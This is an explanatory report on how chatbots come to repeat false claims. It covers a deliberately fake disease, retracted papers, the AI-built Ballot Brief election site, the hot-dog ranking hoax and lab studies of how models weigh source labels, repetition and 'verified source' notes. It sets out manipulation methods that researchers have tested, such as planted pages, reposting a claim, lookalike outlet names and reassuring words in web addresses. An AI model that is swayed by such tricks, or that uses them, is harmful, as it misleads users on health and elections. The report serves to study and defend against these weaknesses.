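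The preprints contained many deliberate clues that they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reported a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanked two characters from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. Its listed funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

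Even a reader who missed the jokes would have had reason to doubt the second preprint. It gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. It sorted patients into skin types such as Q and Z, on a scale that has six types, numbered I to VI. Some of the research it cited had "bixonimania" in the title and was dated 2023, before the team began publicising the disease. A doctor or a capable language model could have checked any of these mistakes in a few seconds.

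Several chatbots still described the disease as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Perplexity, an AI search engine, put its prevalence at one person in 90,000, according to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*.

The reported dates cast some doubt on the usual account that fake papers fooled the chatbots. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and NDTV gives the same date for Gemini's. The first preprint went online on 26 April and the second on 6 May. If those dates are right, Copilot and Gemini had probably found the blog posts, which had even less authority than a preprint.

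The speed also suggests that the chatbots were searching the web, because pretraining is too slow to teach a model a new word within a few weeks. Osmanovic Thunström had designed the test around training data, particularly Common Crawl's archive. Bixonimania was also a complete data void for anyone who asked about it by name, since nobody else had written about it.

More worryingly, chatbots sometimes brought up the disease when the question hadn't named it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing pink eyelids to chatbots, which first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and said she spent long hours at a screen. The published accounts give examples of such answers but not how often they occurred, so they don't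 show how likely an ordinary patient was to hear about the disease.

#### The citation in a medical journal

The disease then got into the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. One sentence, citing the second preprint, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this real condition and said further research was under way.

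The study's measurements did not depend on that sentence. But the preprint's description of its methods mentions the made-up individuals, so it seems that neither the researchers nor the reviewers read it closely. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease existed. That is plausible, since a search could now find the disease in a reviewed journal, but she does not describe testing the chatbots before and after the citation.

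*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* published its article about the hoax on 7 April. Three days later, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content", Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months under the names of Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep.

Several chatbots corrected their answers after *Nature*'s article. A search now finds news reports and a Wikipedia article about the hoax, just as a search for the story of Zelensky's yachts now finds the debunking.

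### Three different mistakes

Bixonimania and the invented scientist both exploited scholarly reputation, but readers and software could make three separate mistakes about them, which need different remedies.

One mistake is to treat a preprint as reviewed work. The bixonimania preprint carried a notice that it had not been peer-reviewed, but in the *Cureus* reference list, only the web address showed that it was a preprint. A 2018 editorial, *Preprints, citations and Nucleic Acids Research*, had warned that formally citing a preprint makes it look equivalent to a reviewed article. Software could fix much of this by checking where each reference was published and keeping the preprint label with the citation.

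The label would not prove that reviewed work is sound. In November 2025, *Scientific Reports*, which had published the study of bought citations, ran an article on autism with an AI-generated diagram. The Swiss research magazine *Horizons* reports that the diagram included the words "Medical frymbial" and showed human legs poking through solid objects.

Treating a citation count as a measure of quality is a different mistake, because the count can be correct. Google Scholar really did list 380 citations for the invented scientist, but they were worthless. Bixonimania didn't need a high citation count. A filter that ignored rarely cited papers would probably have excluded the bixonimania preprints but might have let the invented scientist's through. One that accepted only peer-reviewed journals would have excluded both sets of preprints, but not the *Cureus* article or bought citations in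 journals that claim to use peer review.

A later citation can also look like confirmation. Banchhor and colleagues did not report finding a patient with bixonimania or testing whether blue light caused it. Their sentence about the condition added no more evidence than a copied news report does. A program could discover that only by reading the paper to see what research it described.

Paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell authorship on them, can produce this kind of false support in bulk. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* cites an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. More than 90% came from three Chinese paper mills, and over 40% cited one another. A search of that literature could turn up a false consensus among studies from the same business. Researchers testing AI search have also built such citation chains from ordinary web pages.

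Some paper mills have turned to selling packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations because authors can now get a language model to write a paper for them, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, an article from ALPSP, a trade body for scholarly publishers. The same article reports that one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025. Most of these are probably accidents, where an author copied references from a chatbot without checking them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Even accidental fabrications could do harm, since Google Scholar has listed papers that existed only as references.

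### Retracted papers in AI answers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its endorsement, usually because of fraud or serious error. Copies of the paper often stay online, and other papers go on citing it. A language model may have learned the paper's claims from those copies and citations without being trained on the retraction notice.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that could not search the web. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. He repeated the test with 34,070 articles that had not been retracted.

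| Model | Retracted articles it wrongly called not retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 72B | 88% |

Even the best model recognised only about 29 of the 161. The models' reasons for correct answers were often wrong, even when detailed. The models would probably do worse on obscure retractions than on these high-profile ones, which journalists and other scientists write about.

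The models rarely mistook sound articles for retracted ones. They made 28 false claims of retraction across the 34,070 sound articles when given only titles and abstracts, and 55 when given full texts. Thelwall takes this as a sign that models are unlikely to dismiss valid research. But these low counts are poor evidence that the models can tell good papers from bad ones, because retractions are so rare that a model could do equally well by nearly always answering no.

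These percentages also don't measure how often chatbots give users retracted findings. Thelwall asked about retraction directly, whereas most people ask about a treatment or a disease. A chatbot that searches the web can look up a paper's status, but it may not do so unless asked, and a user who never sees the paper's title can't ask it to check that paper. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small version of Olmo 3 confidently repeating a claim that later research had invalidated.

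Checking for retractions would take little effort and would catch some of these errors, but it works only if the publisher has retracted the paper. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites an estimate that journals have published more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles in 20 years. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 such articles over two years, an unusually large number. Many suspect papers still haven't been retracted, and a chatbot that looks one up will find no warning.

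Careful human reviewers seem to keep most known fakes out of systematic reviews, which gather and assess the research on a question. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews directly cited retracted paper-mill articles between 2013 and 2024. That figure excludes unretracted mill papers, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a chatbot that relied on good systematic reviews for medical questions would probably use fewer fake papers than one that searched for individual studies, though it would get new findings later.

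## The Ballot Brief and other sites written for chatbots

The Ballot Brief, a website about American election candidates, had little reputation, but it became one of the sources that chatbots cited most often before the midterm elections of November 2026. In tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first tended to cite established voter guides run by non-profits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. Werdmuller (2026) quotes these figures in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* and says the site's founder built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers.

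The founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, the video company whose platform powers Donald Trump's Truth Social. Werdmuller worries that the site could lean right, but none of the errors he quotes clearly favours a party. No one has shown that the Ballot Brief is an influence operation. Torres Ezrick runs it under his own name and answered the *Post*'s questions. The case matters because one person with AI tools got an obscure site into a large share of chatbots' answers without earning or faking a reputation, and someone with worse intentions could try the same thing.

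### Three thousand voter guides

The *Post*'s reporters describe their main test in a companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). They had six popular chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. The country has roughly 3,100 counties, so each address probably went to only one chatbot.

Every American voter had a House race on the ballot, so a useful guide had to name the right congressional district. The chatbots named no district in 48% of cases, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong, so about 11% of all the guides pointed voters to the wrong House race. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ made the most errors, on more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest, but only because they usually didn't name a district.

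Some guides included races that did not exist. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude told a Wyoming voter that Curt Meier and Ana Cordova were competing for the US Senate, when one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction.

The reporters traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of them apparently written by AI. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error from myvotega.com, which labels much of its content as AI-generated. A site can apparently get into a chatbot's answers without its owner trying. Kevin Cronin, who owns myvotega.com, was surprised to hear that ChatGPT had cited what he called a small beta site, and he corrected the page.

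The Ballot Brief had its own mistakes. It merged two candidates called Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee jobs. It also credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the Husted error to the *Post*, but the reporting doesn't show any of the other mistakes reaching a chatbot's answer. The 75% figure is based on citations of the site, most of which may have supported accurate statements.

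ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found more reassuring results on ordinary election questions. The chatbots it tested cited mostly government sources, and none affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. The two results may differ because the questions differed. A state government has an official page on how to register, but finding every candidate on the ballot at one address may require several official pages. ISD also found no clear link between the kinds of source a chatbot cited and its accuracy.

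Torres Ezrick told the *Post* that accuracy was "incredibly important" to him. He said the site draws on official government sources and gives users a more complete list of candidates if they enter an address.

Amazon said that Alexa was designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, "not AI-generated databases". It had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said that its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. AI Mode had nonetheless put a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed a retiring incumbent as a candidate. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI did not respond.

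OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Those partnerships had not prevented the errors. OpenAI added that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them. But a voter who opened the Ballot Brief would have found a site full of specific details about candidates, and would have had to check them elsewhere to notice that Husted's record was wrong.

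### Why the chatbots may have chosen it

None of the companies has explained why its chatbot cited the Ballot Brief, so the likely reasons are all inferences.

Software can write a profile of every candidate, including those no newspaper has the staff to cover. For a fact about an obscure candidate, a chatbot may find no other convenient source. But because nobody has to read each profile before it is published, the software can easily combine two men named Robert Garcia into one.

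The format may also have helped, especially with Copilot, which draws on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's current guidelines recommend giving each page a single topic, naming people clearly and stating facts directly. According to the guidelines, single-topic pages are more likely to become sources for AI answers. A profile of one candidate fits that description. But such techniques made no difference in Guerra and colleagues' test, so the format alone probably can't explain the site's success.

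A lack of competing sources is a weaker explanation for why Claude began linking to the Ballot Brief. Some local races may have been data voids, but election offices publish lists of candidates, and Claude had found the non-profits' guides in the first round. Those guides presumably still existed when the links to the Ballot Brief appeared.

The Ballot Brief's success is surprising because obscure domains did badly in Guerra and colleagues' test. But the researchers planted single pages, whereas the Ballot Brief offered many on one subject. Search engines may treat a large, consistent site as an authority on its topic even when it is little known, though nobody has tested that explanation on this case.

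It is also unclear why Copilot cited the site over three times as often as ChatGPT did. Another Search Engine Journal article suggests that, to avoid spam, ChatGPT increasingly limits its searches to particular websites. That could explain some of the difference, but the article infers OpenAI's purpose from the searches.

### A trade in citations

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing or arranging web content so that AI systems select and cite it. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to get pages ranked highly in search results. Agencies now sell GEO, and Microsoft encourages it. Microsoft's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* defines GEO mildly, as understanding how content takes part in "AI-driven experiences". The company also offers a free tool, announced in *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, that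 shows site owners which of their pages AI answers cite and how that changes over time.

Much of this work is harmless. A hospital that moves its visiting hours to the top of a page makes them easier for both patients and chatbots to find. The technique becomes a problem when it gets a page more trust than its content deserves, and a test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain in early 2026 showed how little effort that could take.

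Germain published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest he had made up. The other reporters listed were either invented or real people who had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that Claude did not, though it may have been slower to find the page.

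Hardly anyone had searched for this topic, so Germain's page had no competition. The test shows that a single page could supply a chatbot's whole answer, but not how often that happens with questions people really ask. His commercial examples are more worrying because they involve such questions. A brand of cannabis sweets had got AI to describe its products as "free from side effects", and answers about Turkish hair-transplant clinics and gold investment companies came from press releases promoting the companies those answers favoured. Germain also mentions a study in which, for about 44% of "best product" questions, ChatGPT cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first.

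Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google no longer named him, and ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the story to one misleading or humorous source. But Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers. If the companies fixed anything, they seem to have corrected the famous claim more thoroughly than the underlying weakness.

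A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider*, wrote an article about a later contest in which she came first, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make a chatbot more likely to repeat it when the system doesn't take the denial into account.

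### What Google and Microsoft prohibit

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as well as ordinary results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this added no new rules. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from Google's results.

Several of Google's rules would apply to operations that began without any connection to chatbots. Google bars people from buying an expired web address mainly to exploit its ranking, a practice that resembles the revival of defunct institutions in Indian Chronicles. It treats articles that hackers plant on other people's sites as spam, which would include Ghostwriter's articles. Its ban on copying or translating other sites' content to manipulate rankings could apply to the Pravda network.

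The rule most relevant to the Ballot Brief prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. It applies however the pages were made, so using AI does not in itself break the rule. Torres Ezrick could reasonably argue that candidate profiles help voters. Google would have to judge his main purpose and the value of the pages, which are both harder to establish than a copied logo or a stolen password.

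Microsoft has moved in a similar direction. Bing's old guidelines classed all machine-generated content as malicious. Under the new ones, Bing may exclude large amounts of content produced without oversight or editorial review, and Microsoft also prohibits language engineered to trigger citations. In the same guidelines, Microsoft recognises GEO by name and advises site owners on how to become a source for AI answers. The advice and the ban are compatible in principle, but people will often disagree about whether a passage is clearly written or engineered to be cited.

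Google's policies also describe a source-trust heuristic, under which the company generally presumes that a new page is as good as others on the same domain. This saves it from judging every page afresh, but it is also why people pay to publish on respected sites. Google therefore has a rule against hosting outside content mainly to exploit the host's ranking. Outside the European Economic Area, it may penalise pages that break this rule. Inside the area, it may instead separate them from the main domain, so that they lose the host's reputation but receive no further penalty.

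All these policies apply only to Google's search results. A Google penalty doesn't automatically remove a site from Copilot's answers, and the policies don't require anyone to check whether a page is true.

### How common such pages are

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search engines cite AI-written text. They put 712 real questions people had asked about politics, health and the environment to four products. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector, classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

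| Product | Sources cited per answer | Share of sources judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |

Copilot again relied on such material far more than ChatGPT did, and its average answer included more than two AI-generated sources. ChatGPT's average answer still included about one, roughly the same as Gemini's, because ChatGPT cites so many pages.

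The true share is probably above 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts the researchers had prepared, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. That estimate assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not confirm.

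The flagged pages may have been accurate. The researchers did not check, and some of the pages were on respectable sites, including a US government archive of medical papers. The researchers looked for disclosures on 200 of the flagged pages and found none. However, factually.co, one of the sites with the most flagged pages, acknowledges on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard" and describes itself as an AI-powered research tool.

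Blocking the sites with the most AI-generated pages would not remove much of this material. The top 35 supplied only a quarter of the total, and two-thirds of the sites with any such pages had just one.

A page can be AI-written without being aimed at chatbots, and a person can optimise a page by hand. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the optimisation itself. They collected 3,200 texts, 2,000 of which had undergone one of eight kinds of GEO. They tested existing detectors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses GEO or flags innocent text. The best detector scored 0.880, but flagging every text would have scored 0.770. It relied on word frequencies and had largely learned to recognise AI writing. Among unoptimised texts, its false-alarm rate differed by 56 percentage points between those written by AI and those written by humans.

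To fix this, the researchers trained a detector on pairs of texts. It had to score the second version of a page higher than the first if the changes were GEO, and the same if an AI had only corrected the grammar and phrasing. This training raised one model's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 and cut its gap in false alarms from 26 points to 11.

Chu and colleagues then ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini's search had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them. Among pages with a last-modified date, the flagged share rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026. The researchers present these figures as estimates because nobody can confirm what the owner of a live page intended.

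The remaining 11-point gap matters because, if the false alarms fall mostly on AI-written pages, as seems likely, the spread of ordinary AI writing would raise the estimate even if GEO stayed constant. AI writing probably can't explain the whole increase, since the share of AI-written pages would have had to grow by about 86 percentage points in two years. The dates could also distort the trend, because owners who optimise their pages may update them more often, which would move those pages into the latest year.

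The flagged pages also tended to cite weak sources. An AI agent rated 69% of their citations as hard to verify, meaning the cited site had little editorial accountability or readers could not easily inspect it. The share was 74% for flagged pages returned by Gemini's search and 46% for those from ordinary Google Search. In a separate test, the best agent got such ratings right 83% of the time. The study gives no matching figure for pages the detector did not flag, so it doesn't show whether optimised pages cite worse sources than other pages.

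## Experiments on which source labels models trust

Audits of chatbots rarely show why a model relied on a page, because real pages differ in content, age and search ranking as well as in source. Laboratory experiments can keep the content the same and change only the source's name. Schuster and colleagues did this with invented people and places, so no model could already know the answers.

### Two birthdays for Sarah Kim

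The researchers altered one fact at a time in the records of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. This gave them 7,440 pairs of records that differed in one fact. In one pair, a woman named Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one record and on 14 August 1987 in the other. A model read both records and had to pick a date. The researchers attributed the records to invented sources, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user.

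A model may lean towards one date before it sees any source, often just because that record comes first. The researchers therefore measured how far naming the sources moved it:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither record has a source. The researchers then attribute 1986 to the registry and 1987 to a social media user, and the probability rises to 80%. The preference for the registry is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points. With the records in the opposite order, the probability rises from 45% to 60%, a preference of 15 points, so the average preference is 20 points. A model that always picked the first record would score zero, because naming the sources would change nothing.

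The team tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All were older than the models behind today's chatbots, and some were very small. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last.

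The models also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to what the figure meant and not just to its size. But the models had no way to check the figure, and an adversary can invent any circulation for a fake newspaper.

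The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's answer contradicted the preference it had shown when choosing between records. Asking a chatbot which outlets it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow.

### A repeated claim beats the registry

The ranking broke down when the weaker source's claim appeared twice. The researchers set one government record against a social media claim backed by two users, or by one user quoted twice, and measured how far the models' preference moved from its original value:

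| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical records from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical records from the same user | 30.0 |
| One record naming two users | 6.2 |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim when it appeared twice on the page, even when both copies came from one user. They still favoured the government's claim when two users shared a single record.

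Copies should add nothing, as the earlier calculation with three reports showed, but the models responded strongly to the extra text and only slightly to the extra person. An adversary can supply the same kind of repetition by reposting one story on several sites.

Other models may respond differently to repetition. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models a simulated social media feed in which one claim kept reappearing, then had them rate it alongside new claims. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rated the repeated claim as truer, but GPT-5 nano, the newest of the four, did not. The Qwen model also rated repeated claims as more interesting and important, so it may have favoured anything familiar. The test had no competing source, so it is a poor check on the government comparison.

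### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues told the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice. The instruction weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answers when one record appeared twice as the original gave when each record appeared once. They also trained the copy to stay close to the original when nothing was repeated. The training examples used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the tests used only governments and social media users, so the copy could not succeed by memorising particular kinds of source.

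The researchers combined this training with a prompt to assess each source's credibility. When a claim with no source appeared twice against a government record, the retrained model's preference shifted by 9.55 points, 79.2% less than the 45.9 points before. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the repeated claim came from social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

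The result is promising, but the task was easy because the repeated records were identical. The researchers acknowledge that software could have deleted the duplicates. They don't know whether the training would work on ordinary articles that reword one another, or on a model that reasons before it answers. The retrained model also gave less weight to two different users with matching records. That is right if one user copied the other, but a model that discounts all agreement would also miss genuine corroboration.

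### Identical articles under different names

Experiments with invented sources can show how models treat a type of source, but not how they treat a particular one, such as the *New York Times*. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used the names of real newspapers, journals and shops. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning under different names and asked which was better. Most of the models were small, and the best known were GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano.

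Some of the preferences were sensible. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision, so they were not using a single fixed ranking of journals. Choosing by the journal's name did no harm because the papers were equivalent.

An outlet's name can also outweigh real differences between articles. Khan and colleagues gave the models news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, many of the models' choices followed the names, so a right-leaning article did better under a centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened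 the bias.

The same models could follow more specific instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest Amazon seller 70% of the time when told to prioritize price, up from 48.4%. It seems easier to make a model look for a particular feature than to make it ignore a name it has already read.

Newer models show similar preferences in real searches. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. They compared search results that met the same requirements except for one, and looked at cases where the model selected only one of the two:

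| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the model chose the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured site | Disfavoured site | 68% |
| Neutral site | Neutral site | 19% |
| Disfavoured site | Favoured site | 2% |

These median rates don't prove that the name caused the choice, because a favoured site might have better descriptions. So Song and colleagues took pairs of equally suitable results and swapped their sources without changing the text. Every model chose the same text more often under the favoured name. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 27 percentage points in shopping and 14 in research papers.

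Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences than the older ones, so developers can't assume the problem will fade as models improve. Song and colleagues studied which items models select, not which claims they accept. But an agent that selects papers this way determines which evidence its user will see.

### Lookalike names

Adversaries have reason to copy the names of sources that models trust. Khan and colleagues found that many models treated a newspaper's name, web address and social media accounts alike when the spellings were similar. GPT-4.1 Nano chose AP Fact Check, the Associated Press's fact-checking service, 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its genuine X handle, @apfactcheck.

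Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this reliance on spelling, although they didn't test any lookalikes. Doppelganger's fake web addresses for *Der Spiegel* often differed from the real one only in the ending, so a model that relies on spelling might well give them the magazine's credibility.

Models are also poor at checking who owns a web address. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) found that when models listed a brand's addresses from memory, up to 82% of those they listed were right. But when judging whether a given address belonged to a brand, they scored at most 0.37 out of 1 without outside tools. Always giving the same answer would score 0.33 on an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions. A program that looks up the registration record has a much better chance of being right, because an address's spelling doesn't show who owns it.

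### "According to the verified source"

An adversary may not even need to name a source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and kept those that each model answered correctly. They then repeated these questions with a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and ended with a wrong answer. They did not name the source or offer any evidence.

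| Model | Correct answers that changed to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, both commercial models, also showed this weakness, so small size can't explain it. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never changed its answer, so the weakness isn't inevitable. In the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" note changed the most, so how authoritative the wording sounded mattered, as did the presence of a wrong answer.

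Kumar and Chopra also tested the same wrong answers as suggestions from a user who claimed to be an expert. The note from an unnamed source raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's suggestion slightly lowered it. For Grok 4.20, the note raised the share by 79.6 points and the user's suggestion by 0.8. Developers have worked to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says, but these two models still accepted wrong answers from an unnamed source.

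The researchers then looked for an explanation in the open-weight models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations separately for prompts with and without the source note. The difference between the two averages was a "source direction", which they could subtract from the activations while the model was answering. They found a "user direction" in the same way.

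The two directions were almost parallel, but removing them had different effects. In GPT-OSS, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 77.5 points and slightly increased agreement with the wrong user. Removing the user direction cut agreement with the user by 16.1 points and with the source by only 9.4. Qwen3.5 showed a similar separation. The separation was less clean in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction also cut agreement with the user substantially. At least in some models, training against sycophancy could leave deference to sources largely intact.

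This remedy needs more work. A related method reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%, but it reduced OLMo 3.1's only from 83.4% to 64.0% and barely affected Gemma 4. The method also requires access to a model's internals. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from a source that was right, and a model that ignored every source would score perfectly on their measure.

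The note also differs from a web page because it arrived with the question, so a model might reasonably have assumed that the user wanted it to rely on the note. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the note formatted as a retrieved document. Removing the source direction in that version cut wrong answers by about 20 to 31 points, so the models must have been following the note in that form too. None of these tests involved a live search.

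### Claims inside a web address

Anyone who registers a web address can put a claim in it. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) tested whether such claims affect models that screen addresses for fraud. They combined misspelled versions of 64 brand names with reassuring words such as "official" or "not-phishing", and collected 622,080 judgments from five open-weight models. The models saw the address alone or, in some tests, alongside the brand's name and real address.

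Adding any words can change a model's judgment, so the researchers compared each claim with a harmless term of the same length, such as "not-phishing" with "not-archived". Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert 44.8% of the time when the address included a denial of danger, compared with 90.2% when it included the matching harmless term. The gap appeared even though the prompt gave the brand's real address.

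In another test of the same model, "not-phishing" reduced alerts by 73.4 points compared with the neutral phrase "daily-record". But "not-archived" reduced them by about as much, so the claim of safety made no difference. Without the "not-archived" control, the drop would have looked like an effect of that claim.

Words of approval often backfired when models were checking for fraud. When Llama had no brand information to compare, terms such as "official" raised its alert rate from 32.3% to 98.0%. It apparently treated "official" as a warning sign, whereas the models answering trivia had treated "verified" as a sign that a claim was true. A model's task may therefore matter as much as the label.

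Gemma 3 27B, given the brand's name and real address, was almost unaffected by either kind of claim. The researchers invented all the suspicious addresses using a single pattern, so the figures don't show how often real fraudsters would succeed. The words in an address are not evidence of who owns it, regardless of how a model responds to them.

### When deference is right

Models should still trust some sources more than others. If a civil registry and an anonymous account give different birthdays for Sarah Kim, the registry is the one to choose. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but note that institutions can be captured and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official accounts.

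*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) measured how much deference helps and harms models' accuracy. It tested 11 small and mid-sized open models on exam questions, adding a line saying which answer a person of a certain rank favoured. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without the added line. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 points when a board-certified physician supposedly endorsed the right answer, and fell by 35.6 points when the physician endorsed a wrong one.

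These figures allow a rough calculation of when deference pays. If the physician is right with probability p, and is no more likely to be wrong on one question than another, the expected change in accuracy is:

38.1 × p − 35.6 × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 48%. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model's accuracy would rise by about 31 points, to 85%, so deferring to a competent physician is a good policy for this model.

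But the "physician" was only a line of text. If an adversary wrote that line and always endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy would fall to 18.7%. The model would treat the label the same way, but the label would no longer be evidence of who is speaking. A label's value as evidence depends on how hard it is to fake. A registry's digital signature, which is hard to forge, is better evidence than the word "verified", which anyone can type.

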